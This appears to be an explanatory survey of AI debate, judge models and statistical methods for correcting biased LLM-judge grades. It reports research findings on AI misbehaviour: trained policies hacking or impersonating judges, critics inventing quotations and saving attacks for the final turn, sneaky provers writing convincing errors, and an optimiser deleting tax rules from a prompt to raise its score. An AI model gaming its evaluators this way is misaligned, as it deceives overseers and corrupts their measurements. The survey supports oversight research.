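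Much of debate's overall lead over consultancy comes from the rule that the consultant argues for the wrong answer about half the time. In the study, participants were right in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% of the others. If they had reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, consultancy would have matched debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would have reached about 79%, compared with 70.1% for debate. So in this experiment, debate protected people from an unreliable adviser, but they might have done better with one that was usually right.

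In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on less familiar subjects. The ten topics included supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant saw one exchange, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters relied only on what they had learned in training and had no hidden text.

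Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. This comparison is biased toward debate, because the debate group started 10 points lower by chance and might have improved somewhat on any second attempt. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, which is too few to show clearly that 57.6% is better than guessing or than the 48.8% after consultancy.

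The evidence is stronger if you include two other groups in the study, which also answered before and after a debate and then discussed it. Before the discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59%, which is harder to attribute to chance. The discussions added almost nothing. Weighting each person's vote by their confidence worked better, and groups reached 65.3% accuracy.

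### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues put the same debates to AI judges. These are the results for six of them, without any instructions to hold a particular belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
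| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall after debate is not (p = 0.068), and its accuracy fell slightly more after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Apparently, a persuasive case for a false claim could sway it with or without an opponent.

The AI judges may have differed from the human judges more because of how much they knew beforehand than because they were machines. Most of the AI judges already knew the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate, which also gave the false side a skilled advocate. The human judges started near chance and had more to gain, as did the AI judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Gemma 3 4B, however, ended near chance, probably because it couldn't follow the arguments well enough to stick to the answers it knew.

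The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Among judges assigned a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if it heard good reasons. A judge that didn't change its mind may just have been following the first instruction.

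Rahman and colleagues found more encouraging results when they gave AI judges the profile of a particular kind of person. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without a profile. The debaters in this study had sources to cite, so they could give the judge new information.

### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a debater that defends a false answer isn't lying if it believes that answer, and it may then argue as well as an honest opponent. To test this, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) first measured four models' views on subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The researchers asked each question five times and kept only the 145 on which the models' views stayed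 the same when the question was reworded.

With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, all four models won more debates when they argued for their own view. The researchers take this as support for the assumption behind debate. Another explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' views, since language models learn from similar data. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing, so its own view probably decided much of the outcome. When GPT-5 compared single arguments without seeing the debate, it rated those that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

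The questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate makes a judge more accurate. But it revealed two problems that could affect other debates. When the debaters learned what kind of person the judge was supposed to be, they often chose the side that person would favour instead of their own. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker, who could answer the argument just made and had the last word.

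### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so judges' accuracy with untrained debaters may not carry over to trained ones. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate questions about stories by having it debate itself, and judges became more accurate. An earlier attempt at Anthropic had not produced a significant gain.

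Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate prevents judge hacking, using the Gemini policy and weaker judge described in the section on training. Their procedure works like this:

1. The policy, playing Alice, writes a solution to a competition maths problem.
2. The same policy, playing Bob, writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
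4. If a share r of the eight verdicts favours Alice, she earns r and Bob earns 1 − r. Training then updates the policy in both roles.

The controls were the same policy without Bob, and the same policy with rewards from known answers. The table shows the highest accuracy each reached on problems outside the training set.

| Reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
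| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the known answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). With Bob, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, and the judge's verdicts continued to match the correct answers for much longer. That stability matters more than a 2-point gain at the peak for a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

The size of the 2-point gain is uncertain because it comes from three runs without Bob and four with him. The researchers also warn that their 99.87% probability that debate was better is too high, because they calculated it as if repeated attempts at the same problem were independent.

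Debate may also have delayed hacking partly by slowing training. The researchers used a quarter of the learning rate when Bob was included, and only half of each batch trained Alice. But slow training probably isn't the whole explanation. Alice seemed to have stopped improving well before the end, and she still hadn't started to impersonate the judge, which she did in almost every answer when trained without Bob.

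Two other changes meant to help the judge made things worse. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions. Alice's accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner when she had to write short numbered steps.

### Critics that hack the judge

A critic is a second model that can learn to fool the judge. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem. They think that without such limits, debate training will by default produce a critic that fools the judge. But a 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

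Bob also ignored an instruction to confirm correct solutions, because he earned reward only when the judge rejected them. With the normal judge, he mostly pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem. With a judge that couldn't reason at length, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply to Bob helped keep this weaker judge accurate and her own solutions correct. Her reply made no difference with the normal judge, so extra rounds may be worth adding only when the judge is weak.

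In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to debate solutions to easier maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

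Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising and ended between the results for consultancy and for known answers. The training compares several solutions to the same problem, as GRPO does, so a critic that lowers every score may still leave correct solutions with higher scores than wrong ones. The researchers ran each method only once and put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts.

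It is unclear how much training the critic needs, if any. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated training with less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 hard problems and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted whichever of several solutions did best with the judge, and if the critic chose its critiques the same way.

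On programming problems and formal proofs, accuracy fell when the judge alone selected solutions. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this drop, but choosing the most effective critiques did not significantly improve accuracy further. A reply from the proposer helped on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs.

In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The difference may come from how strongly each experiment optimized the proposer. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions can only find tricks the model already uses fairly often. Reinforcement learning can make rare tricks common over many steps, including tricks that work on a critic that never changes. The test with 28 problems was also too small to detect a modest benefit from a better critic.

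### Training for answers that can be checked

Prover-verifier games are related to debate, but they also train the judge. Kirchner and colleagues applied them to school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They were concerned that training a model only to get the right answer can make its written solutions harder to follow.

Their method trains a small model, the *verifier*, to predict whether a solution is correct. It then trains a larger model, the *prover*, in two roles. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats. The sneaky prover supplies convincing mistakes that the verifier has to learn to reject, but unlike a critic in a debate, it never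 comments on the helpful prover's work.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although only the verifier's approval counted in training. So training a model to write for a small verifier can also make its solutions clearer to people.

But people got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, much as they did with the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Unlike the people, the verifier had learned from many such mistakes. The method also needs known answers to train the verifier and to tell the two provers apart, so it can't be used directly on problems without them. A developer would have to train on problems with known answers and hope the clearer style carries over to the others.

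## How can a biased judge's grades be corrected and calibrated?

Order terms and length control each remove the effect of one known feature. If you also have gold labels for a sample of answers, you can estimate how often the judge is wrong, whatever the cause. You can then correct an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are right, and identify verdicts that need review.

### Agreement corrected for chance

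Developers usually check a judge by counting how often it agrees with people, but some of that agreement is luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, pₑ, is how often the two raters would agree if each kept its usual mix of verdicts but gave them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

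In the 100-answer example from the first section, the judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so it agrees with the gold labels on 54 + 24 = 78 answers. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52. If the false positive rate rises from 40% to 80%, agreement falls to 62% and kappa to 0.11. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the gold labels on 60% of answers and have a kappa of 0.

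Norman and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, all 21 judges had raw agreement that exceeded their kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa, agreed with the experts on 84.9% of comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.511.

The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not 0.51. The likely reason is that their 85% leaves out comparisons the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.51 would mean about 67% agreement over all comparisons, close to the 58% to 66% that Soumik's judges reached on MT-Bench with ties included. Ties probably account for much of the gap, which averaged only 10.2 points on RewardBench, where there are no ties.

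A judge's kappa on one benchmark is also a weak predictor of its kappa on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels record preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record correctness. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on both kinds of benchmark.

### Calibrated confidence

Overall agreement doesn't tell you which verdicts to trust. For that you need the judge's confidence, which can be the probability that the model assigns to its verdict or a number that it writes when asked. A judge is *calibrated* if it is right on 80% of the verdicts to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Here are 100 invented verdicts from an overconfident judge:

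| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 80% | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 95% | 50 | 38 | 76% |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts. In this table it is 0.145. The *Brier score* is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

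This judge has a Brier score of 0.231. Replacing its confidence levels with the figures in the last column would improve the score to 0.207. A judge that was equally accurate but gave 69% confidence every time would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.214. But its confidence would be useless for finding doubtful verdicts, so a judge needs to vary its confidence as well as be calibrated.

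AI judges can be badly overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 72% of AlpacaEval comparisons, with a calibration error of 0.217. Asking the model to state its confidence gave almost the same error.

The researchers reduced the error to 0.095 with a method they call *simulated annotators*. They prompted the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Imitating particular people seems to explain only a small part of the improvement, because examples with random labels reduced the error to 0.113.

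### Using all of the judge's scores

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to every score, but developers usually keep only the most likely one. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. Keeping only the most likely score ties them at 7, while the means of 7.4 and 6.2 show that the judge rates A higher.

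*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time, without an explanation, the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. It also lowered their squared error, which is the same as the Brier score when every label is 0 or 1.

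Much of the gain comes from breaking ties. The most likely scores were equal in 35% of Llama's comparisons, and the mean gave the right answer in 69% of those. This may help with the problem Yagubyan found, where two sets of answers both averaged above 9 out of 10.

Asking for an explanation before the score often made the mean less useful, because the judge then put nearly all the probability on one score. Using the mean, Llama was 72.7% accurate with an explanation and 79.3% accurate without one. Small judges, however, often needed the explanation when they chose directly between two answers. Using the mean also requires access to the model's probabilities, which most providers in the study by Norman and colleagues didn't offer.

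The mean uses more of the judge's opinion, but that opinion can still be biased. If the judge overrates long answers, its mean score for them will also be too high.

### Escalating doubtful verdicts

With a useful measure of confidence, you can accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Jung and colleagues choose the threshold like this:

1. Collect comparisons that people have already judged (500 in the main experiments).
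2. Set a target, such as at most 10% disagreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.
3. Start with a very high confidence threshold. Count the disagreements among the verdicts above it, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement.
4. Lower the threshold until the upper limit would exceed the target.

The upper limit allows for luck in the sample. A threshold with 100 verdicts above it passes only if at most 5 of them disagree with the human verdicts, because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would produce 5 or fewer disagreements only about 6% of the time.

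In one experiment on Chatbot Arena data, Mistral 7B judged first, GPT-3.5 Turbo took the cases where Mistral's confidence was low, and GPT-4 Turbo took what remained. The target was 85% agreement with people; GPT-4 Turbo alone reached about 78%. The three judges together met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave a verdict on 63% of the comparisons. The two cheaper models gave more than four-fifths of those verdicts. Accepting every GPT-4 verdict with a stated probability of at least 85% met the target in only 0.1% of the splits.

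The other 37% of comparisons would go to people, who also find such cases harder. In a separate check, annotators agreed with each other 82% of the time on comparisons the judges had left undecided, compared with 90% on the others. A single person's verdict on one of these undecided comparisons is therefore weaker evidence than usual.

The guarantee assumes the calibration comparisons and the later ones are independent draws from the same population. It also applies only to the accepted verdicts as a whole, so the judge could still be wrong much more often on one kind of answer.

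Bias can also make a judge confidently wrong. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) reduces this problem by averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers. If a judge gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, each answer averages 50%, and the comparison counts as uncertain. Like other methods that swap the order, this doesn't help with a preference for longer answers.

Their threshold rule is more permissive than the one from Jung and colleagues. With a 10% target, it allows 9 wrong verdicts among 100 accepted ones, instead of 5. It accepts more verdicts because it guarantees that the error rate stays within the target only on average across possible calibration samples, while the rule from Jung and colleagues guarantees this for at least 90% of those samples.

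*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a second method of evaluation for uncertain cases, which leaves fewer of them undecided.

### Correcting an average

To compare models, you usually need the share of answers that are correct more than you need each verdict. Let θ be that share and p the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts correct answers at its true positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at its false positive rate (FPR), so

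p = θ · TPR + (1 − θ) · FPR

Subtracting FPR from both sides gives p − FPR = θ · (TPR − FPR), and therefore

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the 100-answer example, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60, the correct share. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

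The formula also shows how raw grades distort comparisons. With this judge, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 75%. The judge halves the real difference because TPR − FPR is 0.5.

Dividing by TPR − FPR restores the difference, but it also magnifies any error in the estimated rates. If TPR − FPR is only 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. When TPR equals FPR, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true share of correct answers from its verdicts.

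A confidence interval has to account for uncertainty in the estimated error rates as well as in the acceptance rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. For most values of the true share, intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never contained that share. Intervals that accounted for both sources of uncertainty contained it about 95% of the time, which is the intended rate.

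If people have to label a sample anyway, you could also ignore the judge and use the average of the human labels. Lee and colleagues found that this was more precise on Chatbot Arena data than correcting any of the seven judges they tested. Their formula implies that, for a model that answers correctly half the time, correcting the judge is more precise than using the human labels alone only if the judge correctly grades more than about 85% of the right answers and more than about 85% of the wrong ones.

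### Prediction-powered inference

You can combine the judge's verdicts with the human average. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the judge's average error on a labelled sample to its average on all the answers:

estimate = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human label − judge's verdict) on the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it accepts 142 and people accept 122, so its acceptance rate is too high by 20/200, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting this average error from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 60%. The method also works for scores from 1 to 10, because it needs only the average error.

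A later version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor predictors of the human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that PPI++ uses only the average of the human labels when the judge is useless.

The next table compares the methods for the 100-answer example, where 60% of answers are correct and the judge's TPR is 90%. It assumes people label a random sample of 200 answers and the judge grades so many answers that its acceptance rate is practically exact. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

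| Method | FPR 40% | FPR 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Error-rate formula | ±10.7 | ±48 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.4 | ±7.7 |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 | ±6.7 |

Even with the better judge, PPI++ is only modestly more precise than the 200 human labels alone. Matching its precision without the judge would take about 280 human labels.

The error-rate formula can use labels from a batch with a different share of correct answers, whereas prediction-powered inference needs labels from the batch you want to grade. Suppose 90% of the answers in a new batch are correct, and the judge's TPR and FPR stay at 90% and 40%. The judge then accepts 85% of the answers. The formula correctly gives (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 90%, while subtracting the old average error of 10 points gives 75%.

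### When the judge treats two models differently

The formula works on a new batch only if the error rates stay the same. They can differ between models, because one model's mistakes may be easier to spot than another's. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (TPR − FPR of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

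| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models gave a much worse result than making no correction, and the interval did not reveal the problem. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead threefold. The overestimate was nearly the same with a second judge, so the labelled sample was probably unrepresentative.

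Fiedler recommends reporting how you corrected the scores, how many labels you used, and whether the compared models shared those labels. He also recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and saying which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. If the rates differ a lot or TPR − FPR is small, he advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

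### When training changes the error rates

Suppose a developer measures the error rates, trains a policy against the judge, and uses the old rates to correct the new scores. Training has raised the false positive rate from 40% to 80%, so the judge now accepts 86 of the 100 answers. The formula gives

(0.86 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.92

but only 60% of the answers are correct. The corrected figure is further from the truth than the raw acceptance rate. Subtracting the old average error of 10 points would give 76%, which is also wrong. More labels for the old answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

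If the developer measures the rates again, the formula gives (0.86 − 0.80) / (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.60. But 200 labels leave an uncertainty of 48 points, as the table of margins shows. The judge now adds almost no information beyond the human labels.

Guarantees for accepted verdicts fail for the same reason, since a policy can learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts with high confidence. Jung and colleagues tested their method on answers from models that were not in the calibration data, and it still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but those models had not been trained against the judges.

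Some newer methods try to detect such changes. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests tracking the confidence thresholds and recalibrating when they drift too far. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each known type of input and uses a cautious one for unfamiliar input. These checks may miss judge hacking if the new answers look ordinary, as most did in Wang's experiments.

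Tuning a judge on a small set of labels can also make it look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge of code quality that reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 code directories used to tune it. On the full set of 54, the same prompt reached 51.9%. If the judge still matched the labels on 12 of the original 15, it matched them on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. However, human experts had scored only the original 15, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the rest, so errors in those labels may explain some of the drop.

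### What to measure again

The labels should come from a random sample of the answers you want to grade, written by the current version of the model. Each new round of training or new type of task therefore requires new labels. Comparing two models requires a sample from each. If the judge picks the best of sixteen answers, the sample should come from the answers it picks, because these include the wrong answers it overrates most. None of these labels should have been used to tune the judge.

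If you change the judge or its prompt, you can reuse the existing human labels by running the new judge on the same answers, as long as the model that wrote them hasn't changed.

During training, a developer could have experts check 200 accepted answers at regular intervals to see whether the answers the judge accepts are still as likely to be correct. In the 100-answer example, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 77% to 63%. With 200 labels at each check, the margins of error for those figures are about 6 and 7 points, small enough to detect a fall of that size. These checks don't estimate the model's overall accuracy.

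### Labels that share the bias

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the raters accept all 60 but also accept 20 wrong answers whose confident tone persuades them. Prediction-powered inference will estimate that 80% of the answers are correct. More labels from the same raters will make that estimate more precise without moving it toward the true 60%.

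The guarantees for accepted verdicts have the same limit. Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with the majority of human annotators, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that such guarantees do not certify correctness.

Modelling raters' errors helps only if the raters make different errors. The BayesJudge model of Zhang and colleagues estimates each rater's error rates, so it can give less weight to an unreliable rater. But it has no gold labels and assumes that raters are usually right, so it can't detect the error when the same answers mislead all the raters.

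Wrong labels do even more damage when a system is optimised to match them. In one of Wahi's cases, a software error had marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The system under test correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge counted this as a mistake. An automatic optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the system's prompt to improve its score.

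Correcting a shared bias requires labels from a source without that bias. For a program, the source can be a full set of hidden tests. For an answer about a long text, it can be several careful readers who have the text and no time limit, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Such labels are too expensive to collect for every answer in a training run, but a developer may be able to afford them for a sample of 200 answers.
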